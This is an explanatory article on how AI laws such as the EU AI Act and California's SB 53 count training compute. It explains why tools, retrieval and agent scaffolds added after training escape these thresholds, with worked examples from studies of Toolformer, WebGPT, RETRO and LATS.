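# Training-compute thresholds and the capability that tools and retrieval add after training

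## What does a training-compute threshold count, and what is added afterwards?

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law or policy attaches duties to an AI model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Companies whose models exceed it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A 2023 United States executive order used 10^26 for a similar purpose. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

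A training-compute threshold counts the computation used to train a model. After training ends, people can extend the model's abilities without adding to that total by connecting it to search engines, document collections and software that runs code.

### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used in a fixed pattern of calculations. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens.

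Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second. The law-journal article compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, and in that comparison the chip's rating corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full rating.

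A rule of thumb leads from the size of a model to its training compute. To pass one token through the model (the forward pass), the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. To work out how each parameter should change (the backward pass), it needs about twice as many, so 4 more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

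*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this formula for its table of training compute. The European Commission (2025) offers developers the same formula in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 63% of the European threshold. The developer could train the same model on almost 24 trillion tokens before exceeding the threshold.

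The rule is approximate because it leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step that relates each token to the others in a passage. That computation grows with the length of the passage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the rule with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10^25 and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% apart. The gap can be wider. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports a full count for Llama 2 70B that is 1.20 times the rule's figure. The same correction would raise the 70-billion-parameter example to about 7.6 × 10^24, still below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% either way, so a developer with a total close to 10^25 has some room for judgement.

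Sources also disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run over general text. Their reasons are partly practical, because a single model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, many times. This is often done by a downstream developer, a company that builds on a model somebody else trained. The European Commission wants a cumulative figure that includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discards. It excludes the compute used for testing the model and for failed experiments.

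Whether to count compute used after pre-training once mattered little, because fine-tuning typically took around 1% as much compute as pre-training. It matters more now. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on the stages after pre-training.

### Why regulators count compute

The main reason for using training compute is that it correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls along regular curves, called scaling laws, as developers increase training compute, data and parameters together. The capabilities regulators care about improve less predictably. According to the law-journal article, arithmetic performance in the GPT-3 family stayed close to zero in the smaller models and then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute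 gives some indication of average performance across many tasks but is a poor guide to performance on any single task. They add that the link has weakened as developers put more effort into later stages of training and into computation at the time of use. Even Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Training-compute thresholds are useful largely because developers can estimate compute before training begins. A capability test needs a finished model, whereas a company about to occupy thousands of chips for months has already worked out its compute budget. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross a threshold.

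An outsider can also check the number by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed and the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. For the 70-billion-parameter example, chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of their rating would need about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about 46 days on 4,000 chips. A cloud company's usage records could show roughly how many chip-hours were used without revealing the model's design or its training data. In a comparison of 23 estimates that Erben and colleagues present, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This check could therefore expose a developer who reports a tenth of the true figure, but not one who underreports by a fifth.

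Training with more compute also costs more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, at a price they call optimistic, so a threshold at that level exempts most university groups and small firms. A developer can arrange a low benchmark score more easily than it can stay below a compute threshold, because cutting compute produces a weaker model if the methods stay the same.

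Counting parameters instead would be simpler still, and anyone who holds the weights could do it, but the count leaves out how much data the model was trained on. If the 70-billion-parameter model were trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its size would stay the same, but its training compute would rise to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the threshold. In a real example from the European Commission's annex, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

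Design choices also make the parameter count a less reliable guide to capability. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active in processing each token, so a developer can add many more without a matching rise in capability. For these models, "parameters" in the formula above means the active ones. Developers can also prune a finished model, deleting parameters often with little loss of capability.

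### The model and the system around it

Everything so far concerns the model, meaning the weights. People nearly always use a system, which combines the weights with a datastore, tools, a scaffold and a set of permissions. Heim and Koessler point out that there is no agreed border between model and system. They count source code as part of the model and everything beyond it, including calls to other software, as part of the system.

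A datastore is a collection of documents outside the model, from a company's manuals to a large copy of the web. Retrieval finds relevant passages in a datastore and adds them to the model's input, so the model can use text that was not in its training data. A tool call is a request the model outputs for an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The program's result is then added to the model's input.

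The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that runs the model in a loop, manages its memory and passes on its tool calls. Permissions determine which calls go through. Two systems can have the same weights even if one may only read web pages and the other may also send email, install software and spend money.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, grouped such additions with prompting methods and some kinds of fine-tuning as "post-training enhancements". Most of the enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Adding an enhancement typically required a one-time use of less than 1% of the original training compute. They estimated about 0.1% for Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other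 tools. In the 70-billion-parameter example, an extra 0.1% would raise the total from 6.300 × 10^24 to 6.306 × 10^24.

Those figures are three years old, and training a model at length to use tools may now take far more compute. A cumulative count includes that compute, but attaching the tool does not add to the count.

### One question, step by step

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model is part of a research assistant, and a user asks how much warmer the last five summers in Seville were than the average summer of 1961–1990. The training data predates the latest temperatures. The token counts below are illustrative.

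| Step | What does the work | In the training count? |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier, the developer trains the weights on 15 trillion tokens | Training cluster | Yes: 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| The developer fine-tunes the model to write tool calls | Training cluster | Yes if the count is cumulative, no if it covers pre-training only |
| The scaffold joins the question to its instructions (500 tokens); the model outputs a search request (50) | Model in use | No |
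| The search engine finds monthly temperature records, and the scaffold places them in the input (4,000) | Search software | No |
| The model processes the records and writes a short program (300) | Model in use | No |
| The interpreter runs the program and returns the averages (20) | Ordinary processor | No |
| The model writes the answer (130) | Model in use | No |

The steps marked "model in use" consume inference compute, the operations spent each time someone uses a trained model, which the training count excludes. Inference needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a figure that *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives in detail. For this model, that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The whole exchange of 5,000 tokens uses about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, provided the software stores its intermediate results and doesn't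 process the same text twice. Training took nine billion times as much. But inference compute adds up across hundreds of millions of users, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that for a widely used system it can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

Adding inference compute to the count wouldn't capture what happened in Seville either. The program needs only about a hundred additions to average the monthly figures. The answer was right because the records were available and an interpreter did the sum, and neither of these adds many operations to any count.

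Some techniques do increase capability by using more inference compute, for instance by having the model produce many answers and choosing the best, so a developer can trade training compute for inference compute. Erben and colleagues exclude these techniques from the count too, as they do anything that changes no parameters. They also say that a threshold for model developers cannot cover inference methods that downstream developers adopt.

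### Two different failures

Two things can go wrong here, and they call for different repairs.

One risk of a compute threshold is that nobody examines a model that falls below it. If a 70-billion-parameter model is trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, its developer owes no evaluation for large-scale risks under the compute test alone. A downstream developer may then add a specialist datastore, a code interpreter and a scaffold that lets the model work for hours. If the resulting system can do what regulators feared from a model above the threshold, the threshold was set in the wrong place or measured the wrong thing. Heim and Koessler refer to this risk when they warn that a high threshold may be "underinclusive", although they still defend compute as a first filter.

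Evaluators may also test a model without its tools. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This triggers the duty to evaluate, and testers examine the model without any tools. Customers then get the same model with web search, a code interpreter and permission to act. The test result may be accurate, but for a configuration that no customer uses. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements during the test because people will use the enhanced model.

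Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the 70-billion-parameter model, but testers could still underestimate its capability if they didn't equip it with good tools. Better tests only help with models that a rule requires to be tested. A regulator who made both changes could still underestimate what a model will be able to do, because evaluators can only attach tools that exist at the time of the test. Davidson and colleagues argue for this reason that a decision to release a model may have to allow for enhancements that nobody has built yet.

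## What do AI laws say about tools, retrieval and later modifications?

Connecting a finished model to a search engine adds nothing to its compute total under the European Union's AI Act, and almost nothing under California's law on frontier models. California's only other test is the developer's revenue. In the European Union, the Commission can also apply the strictest duties to an individual model regardless of its compute total, and its decision may take into account, among other things, which tools the model can use.

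### Two lines in the AI Act

The AI Act puts its duties for models on the provider, normally the company that develops a model and places it on the European market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. Only providers of models "with systemic risk" have the heavier duties attached to the 10^25 threshold. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

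The training-compute threshold for a general-purpose model is much lower. The Act defines such a model by its generality, without giving a figure, but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) convert this to 10^23 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train a billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The model must also be able to generate text or speech, or to generate images or video from text.

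It treats 10^23 FLOP as only an indication that a model meets the definition. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train doesn't meet it if the model can only transcribe speech, and a model below 10^23 can still qualify by handling a wide range of tasks well. The 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 63 times the lower threshold but still below the upper one.

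Article 51 sets the upper threshold. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that the presumption is wrong, but it must supply the evidence, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason not to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

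The European Commission strongly advises a provider who contests the presumption to describe the model's expected tool use and context length (how much text it can take in at once), along with its size, data and training methods. The Commission evidently thinks tools affect what a model can do, but in this procedure it asks about them only after a model has reached the compute threshold and its developer is contesting the presumption. A developer whose model used 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations in training, just under the threshold, does not have to notify the Commission.

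The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a secondary rule that the main law authorises it to adopt, and Article 51 requires it to do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art. The figure was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, as the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

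That complaint supports a higher threshold, which would spare the developers of middling models an evaluation they may not need. It would also leave more models that the Commission could bring under the rules only by individual decision, and setting the criteria for those decisions is apparently considered less urgent.

### What enters the European count

Recital 111 of the Act says that total training compute includes compute used for methods meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The European Commission draws from this the general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning, for generating private synthetic data, and for the earlier training of any weights that the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point.

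When a developer distils a large "parent" model into a smaller one, which learns to imitate the parent's outputs, the smaller model's total excludes the compute that trained the parent. A developer could train a parent with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, distil it into a model using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and report for the smaller model only the 3 × 10^24 plus the compute used to generate private training examples. The total also excludes compute used for auxiliary models, such as the reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, and for synthetic data that anyone can download.

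Attaching a tool adds nothing to this total. The phrase "all compute that contributed" might seem to cover preparing a datastore, since many retrieval systems run a small model over every document to make it searchable. The Commission gives no example of that kind, and the amounts are too small to matter. Passing 10 billion tokens through an indexing model with 300 million parameters takes 2 × (3 × 10^8) × 10^10 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model.

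Training after release also counts toward the threshold. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, and it expects the provider to keep tracking the total. The 70-billion-parameter model is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the 10^25 threshold. If its developer uses more than that on two years of further reinforcement learning, the model crosses the threshold long after its release, and the developer must then notify the Commission.

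This is the Commission's reading, and it is a little hard to reconcile with the recital's phrase "prior to deployment". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Designation below the line

The European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the provision as a way to account for models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the threshold.

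Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters, which the Commission did not use when it chose its lower threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives further examples: the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and "the tools it has access to". The Annex mentions tools in the item on evaluations of the model's capabilities. This suggests that the Commission should consider tools when judging what the model can do, and that access to a browser would not qualify a model by itself.

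The European Commission writes in its published answers about AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation, though it calls its views on agents preliminary.

European law therefore takes tools into account, but designation probably offers less protection than the wording suggests. The Commission expects the level of the "most advanced models" to rise over time and refuses to tie it to a fixed level of capability. Suppose that search and a code interpreter raise a small model to the level that frontier models had reached two years earlier. The frontier models have the same tools by then, so the small model may be no closer to designation than it was without them. If the capability was dangerous two years earlier, it is probably still dangerous unless defences have improved. A model can also be designated for equivalent "impact", but this ground helps more with models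 that have very many users than with a specialist system that has a few hundred.

The Commission also has to find out about the model before it can designate it. A developer whose model is below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, which therefore depends on its own staff, the scientific panel and whatever the public finds out. The panel is new and held its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The provider's additional duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation, and the provider may ask for a reassessment six months later.

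It is also unclear whose tools count. Downloaded weights have no access to tools until somebody connects some. The phrase fits best where the developer supplies the tools or trains the model to use them. If a customer attaches a specialist laboratory database, the Commission would have to argue that this access belongs to the model. The original developer would then bear the duties that follow from designation, even though it may not know about the database.

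### When a downstream developer becomes a provider

The European Commission treats a downstream developer who modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is that training the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

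For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning on the scale of Toolformer's, at about 0.1% of the original compute, would use less than 1/300 of that. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the rule forward-looking. It made the limit relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a single absolute limit would have applied unequally to large and small models.

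The new provider's basic duties cover only the modification, so it must document what it changed and which data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must also meet the evaluation and security duties and notify the Commission.

If a downstream developer cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a company that knows the training compute can use up to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP on changes before it becomes a provider, while a company that cannot find it out becomes one at a sixty-third of that amount.

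There also seems to be a gap just below 10^25 FLOP. If a customer adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of further training to a model that required 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the customer has added only 22% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third rule, and the original developer did none of the extra training. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could respond that one third is only indicative and that the customer has changed the model's capabilities significantly.

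I doubt the same argument would succeed if applied to a company that only attaches tools, even though a code interpreter can change what people can do with a model.

The Commission's test concerns changes to the model, and its guidelines treat building a model into a product separately. A company that does this is the provider of an AI system, and the Act has different rules for systems.

### The United States

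In President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" required at least tens of billions of parameters and a high level of performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. A model also met the definition if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the reporting duty depended on training compute and applied above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

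The order's wording about easy modification came closer to addressing fine-tuning and tools than either compute threshold did. It had little effect on a model like the 70-billion-parameter one, which had enough parameters to meet the definition but used only a sixteenth of the compute that triggered the general reporting duty. These provisions ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and sets no parameter threshold. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A lawyer could perhaps argue that a permanently attached set of tools is a material modification, but this would make no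 practical difference, because the law counts the computing power used to make the modification, and attaching a code interpreter takes almost none.

Every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it deploys one and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself uses or intends to use, so on the natural reading, a customer who lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model has neither set of duties.

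New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and a $500 million revenue condition that replaced an earlier test based on training cost. Illinois' SB 315 also has a revenue condition. These conditions make sense if building a dangerous model takes a lot of money, but less so if a small firm can get much of the capability by attaching software to downloaded weights.

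### One company, three tools and no retraining

Suppose a company with forty employees downloads the 70-billion-parameter model, which its developer already offers in Europe. The company adds web search, a code interpreter and a private collection of chemistry papers without changing the weights, then sells the result as a research assistant in France, California and New York.

| Rule | What matters | New duty for the company | New duty for the original developer |
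|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 10^25 presumption | Cumulative training compute | None | None; the total stays at 6.3 × 10^24 |
| AI Act, one-third rule | Compute for further training | None; it did no training | None |
| AI Act, designation | A decision by the Commission, which may weigh tools | None | Systemic-risk duties, if the Commission designates the model |
| AI Act, rules for systems | What the product does and where people use it | Yes, as provider of the system | None |
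| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, then revenue | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 operations and revenue | None | None |

The company's European duties come from selling a system. It must not build one that manipulates people in ways the Act prohibits, and it must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the disclosure requirement from 2 August 2026. Stricter rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. Those rules start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

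This classification depends on where people use the system. A chemistry assistant would not be high-risk just because it is good at planning a dangerous synthesis. So unless the Commission designates the underlying model, neither company has to find out whether the three additions have created a large-scale risk.

If the original developer has clearly barred others from distributing or using its model in the European Union, the European Commission would instead regard the forty-person company as the provider of the model itself, because the company brought it to the European market. The company would then have to produce documentation and a training-data summary for a model it did not train, even if it had added no tools.

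If the original developer adds the three tools to its own product, it must keep its documentation up to date, but the training-compute total stays the same and the developer gains no duty to evaluate systemic risk. A developer whose model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train already has that duty because of the training compute, whether or not it adds tools. It must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, and under the EU Code of Practice that assessment includes agentic use.

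California has a similar but looser rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Adding new tools without changing the model's weights may or may not count as a substantial modification.

### Are the thresholds silent on inference?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act's 10^25 presumption, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and concludes that all of these thresholds are "silent on inference". The comparison leaves out the American state laws, but its conclusion also applies to California's definition. The compute counted toward these thresholds does not increase when customers run a model for longer, sample more answers or give it a search engine.

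The European Commission counts some inference toward training compute. When a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the forward passes that produce the data are included. Generating a trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model takes 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of that model's original training compute.

Ansari's broader statement that every regime triggers its obligations on training compute is wrong for designation under the AI Act. The Commission can designate a model at 10^24 FLOP and can consider its autonomy and tools when doing so. Ansari is still right that no obligation begins at a given amount of inference, since designation has no threshold for tokens generated or hours of autonomous work.

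A developer can calculate from its planned chip-hours whether a model will cross 10^25, but it has no comparable way to predict whether the Commission will designate a smaller model. Until the Commission does so, the systemic-risk rules don't require the developer to test that model with tools.

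## How can a gain from tools be expressed as training compute?

A legal threshold is set in operations, while the benefit of a search engine or a code interpreter is measured in extra correct answers on a test. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed converting better test scores into operations by estimating how much more training compute the model would have needed to get the same score without the tool. They called this the compute-equivalent gain. Their figures describe models from about 2020 to 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers have continued to use the measure.

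### From a test score to a quantity of compute

The calculation has four steps.

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, on a benchmark.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute and measure the new performance, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the gain.

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, solves 50% of a set of problems alone and 60% with a code interpreter. If a model of the same family would need 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP of training to solve 60% without the interpreter, the compute-equivalent gain is fivefold. On those problems, the model with the interpreter performs like one trained with about three times the European threshold. On problems where an interpreter is useless, it still performs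 like a model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A compute-equivalent gain therefore describes one enhancement on one benchmark, whereas extra training usually improves a model at many tasks.

Step 3 causes most of the difficulty because it involves a model that usually nobody has trained. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results. They compared small enhanced models with larger models without enhancements, and divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. They treated this ratio as a lower bound on the gain when the smaller model scored higher, and as a rough estimate when the two nearly tied.

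When neither comparison was available, they fitted a curve to the scores of bare models and extended it to p*. The simplest curve is log-linear, which means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, b. An enhancement that adds d points then has this gain:

C′/C = 10^(d/b)

Because b is in the exponent, a small error in b changes the gain a lot. An enhancement worth 30 points has a gain of 100 if b is 15 and 1,000,000 if b is 5.

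### Toolformer, worked through

Toolformer, the tool-using model from the first section, was built from GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. It could use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. Davidson and colleagues estimated GPT-J's training compute at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP and GPT-3's at 3.1 × 10^23, about 21 times as much. Because Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, they assigned it a gain above 20 on all three.

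On another group of question-answering tests, Toolformer did worse than GPT-3 but better than OPT-66B, which took about seven times as much compute to train as GPT-J. Toolformer's gain on these tests was therefore above 7. On questions in other languages, access to a translator did not significantly improve its results, which corresponds to a gain of 1.

The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps on batches of 128 passages with 1,024 tokens each, or about 260 million tokens. By the rule from the first section, that takes 6 × (6 × 10^9) × (2.6 × 10^8), or roughly 10^19 FLOP. This is 0.06% of the original training compute, which Davidson and colleagues round up to 0.1%. They leave out the compute that the developers used to generate and filter the training examples, but a European count would include it.

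The individual test scores make "above 20" harder to interpret. For factual knowledge, Toolformer called its question-answering system 98% of the time, and that system is itself a language model trained to answer questions. The gain came mainly from connecting one model to another, but the estimate ignores the compute that went into the question-answering model.

On ASDiv, one of the arithmetic tests, GPT-J solved 7.5% of the word problems, GPT-3 14.0% and Toolformer 40.4%. With its tools switched off, Toolformer still solved 14.8%, so fine-tuning alone was enough to beat GPT-3 and justify the "above 20" figure on this test. The calculator added more than 25 percentage points, which a lower bound of 20 doesn't reflect.

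In the test of date calculations, Toolformer, which can use a calendar, got 27.3% right, against 3.9% for GPT-J and 0.8% for GPT-3. A calendar helps a model that doesn't know today's date. But GPT-3, the larger of the two models without tools, did worse than GPT-J, so these scores are no evidence that 20 times more training would have helped as much as a calendar.

Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families with different training data, and Davidson and colleagues list the Toolformer estimate among those that such differences make less reliable. Results on the TriviaQA quiz benchmark show how much these differences can matter. GPT-J scored 43.9, OPT-66B 45.7, Toolformer 48.8 and GPT-3 65.9. By the lower-bound method, Toolformer's gain is above 7 because it beat OPT-66B. A log-linear curve drawn from GPT-J to GPT-3 instead puts the gain at about 2, because Toolformer's score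 is only 22% of the way from GPT-J's to GPT-3's. OPT-66B apparently scored low for its compute, which inflates the ratio for any model that beats it.

### A browser, a datastore and an agent

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models to use a text-based web browser. The model searched, followed links, scrolled and saved quotations, then wrote an answer with references. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions. Training on these demonstrations took about 0.01% of GPT-3's training compute.

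Davidson and colleagues give WebGPT a gain of about 13, based on an experiment that varied the number of demonstrations and the size of the model. Using eight times as many demonstrations helped more than increasing the model's size by a factor of 13, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Every model had the browser, so the gain does not measure the browser's value.

The trends that Nakano and colleagues report are consistent with that reading. Doubling the demonstrations raised the score by about 0.13, so three doublings add about 0.39. Doubling the parameters raised it by about 0.09, so going from 13 billion to 175 billion, which is 3.75 doublings, adds about 0.34. The experiment shows that a little practice with a tool can improve a model as much as a lot of general training. To measure the effect of the browser itself, the researchers would have needed to compare these models with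 others that had no browser.

This also explains why the 2023 cost estimates give WebGPT's inference cost as unchanged. Adding demonstrations doesn't affect that cost, although adding a browser raises it because the model can take up to 100 browsing actions before it starts to write.

The retrieval estimate comes from a cleaner comparison. In *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues built RETRO, a system that divides text into short chunks, finds similar chunks in a datastore and feeds them to the model through additional layers. To add retrieval to a finished model, they froze its existing weights and trained only the new parts, using 3% as many text sequences as in pre-training. This one-time training took less than 3.3% of the original compute, and inference then needed less than 10% more compute than before.

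The benchmarks measured how well each model predicted text. On C4, a collection of web pages, a 172-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it, and a 425-million-parameter model with retrieval beat a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it. Davidson and colleagues convert these results into gains of 8 and 17. On Wikitext103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, even the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest model without it, for a gain of 43. Retrieval made almost no difference on a set of news summaries or on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

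The 43 is partly a result of overlap between the test and the datastore. In a separate Wikitext103 experiment, Borgeaud and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Without retrieval, perplexity was 23.0. Retrieval from Wikipedia lowered it to 19.0, and retrieval from the full datastore of 1.8 trillion tokens lowered it to 3.9. The team attributed part of that fall to overlapping text their filters had missed.

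But copying can't explain the whole gain. Retrieval still helped on passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the nearest text in the datastore, and Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that overlap accounts for only a modest fraction of the gains overall. They report that a model with retrieval matched models with ten times more parameters on certain datasets.

LATS is an agent, a scaffold that lets a model act, look at the results and try again. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The model proposes five solutions, runs them against tests written by a language model and reflects on the failures. It repeats this up to eight times and submits the solution with the best result.

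GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8% of the problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 80.1%. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so Davidson and colleagues used outside estimates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. By those estimates, adding LATS was equivalent to increasing GPT-3.5's training compute more than tenfold.

LATS required no training, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it used 80 times as much inference compute, because it ran eight rounds of five solutions with two model calls for each. If a developer instead trains with ten times the compute and increases parameters and data in equal proportion, the resulting model needs only about three times as much compute per token to run. LATS therefore takes less compute than training a larger model if the aim is to show that a small model can solve a problem once, but more if the aim is to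 run a popular product. LATS also improved the larger model, GPT-4, which solved 92.7% with it. The gap between the models narrowed, but GPT-4 stayed ahead.

| Enhancement | What the estimate compares | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | A 6-billion-parameter model with tools and GPT-3 | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
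| WebGPT | More demonstrations and a larger model, both with a browser | About 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged by the demonstrations |
| RETRO | Small models with retrieval and larger ones without | 8 to 43 on two datasets, almost none on two others | Below 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| LATS on HumanEval | GPT-3.5 with the agent and GPT-4 alone | Above 10 | None | About 80 times |

The one-time figures include only compute, not the labour of recording WebGPT's demonstrations, the work of building the tools or, for RETRO, the storage of a very large datastore. The most compute-intensive enhancement in the 2023 survey used about 10% of the original training compute, well below the European Commission's one-third limit for modifications.

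### When more training does not help

The second estimate for WebGPT is much larger. Davidson and colleagues calculate a gain above 220 on TruthfulQA for the browser together with best-of-n, a method in which the model writes several answers and a separately trained scoring model picks one. They reason that these additions improved the smallest model, with 760 million parameters, more than moving to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have.

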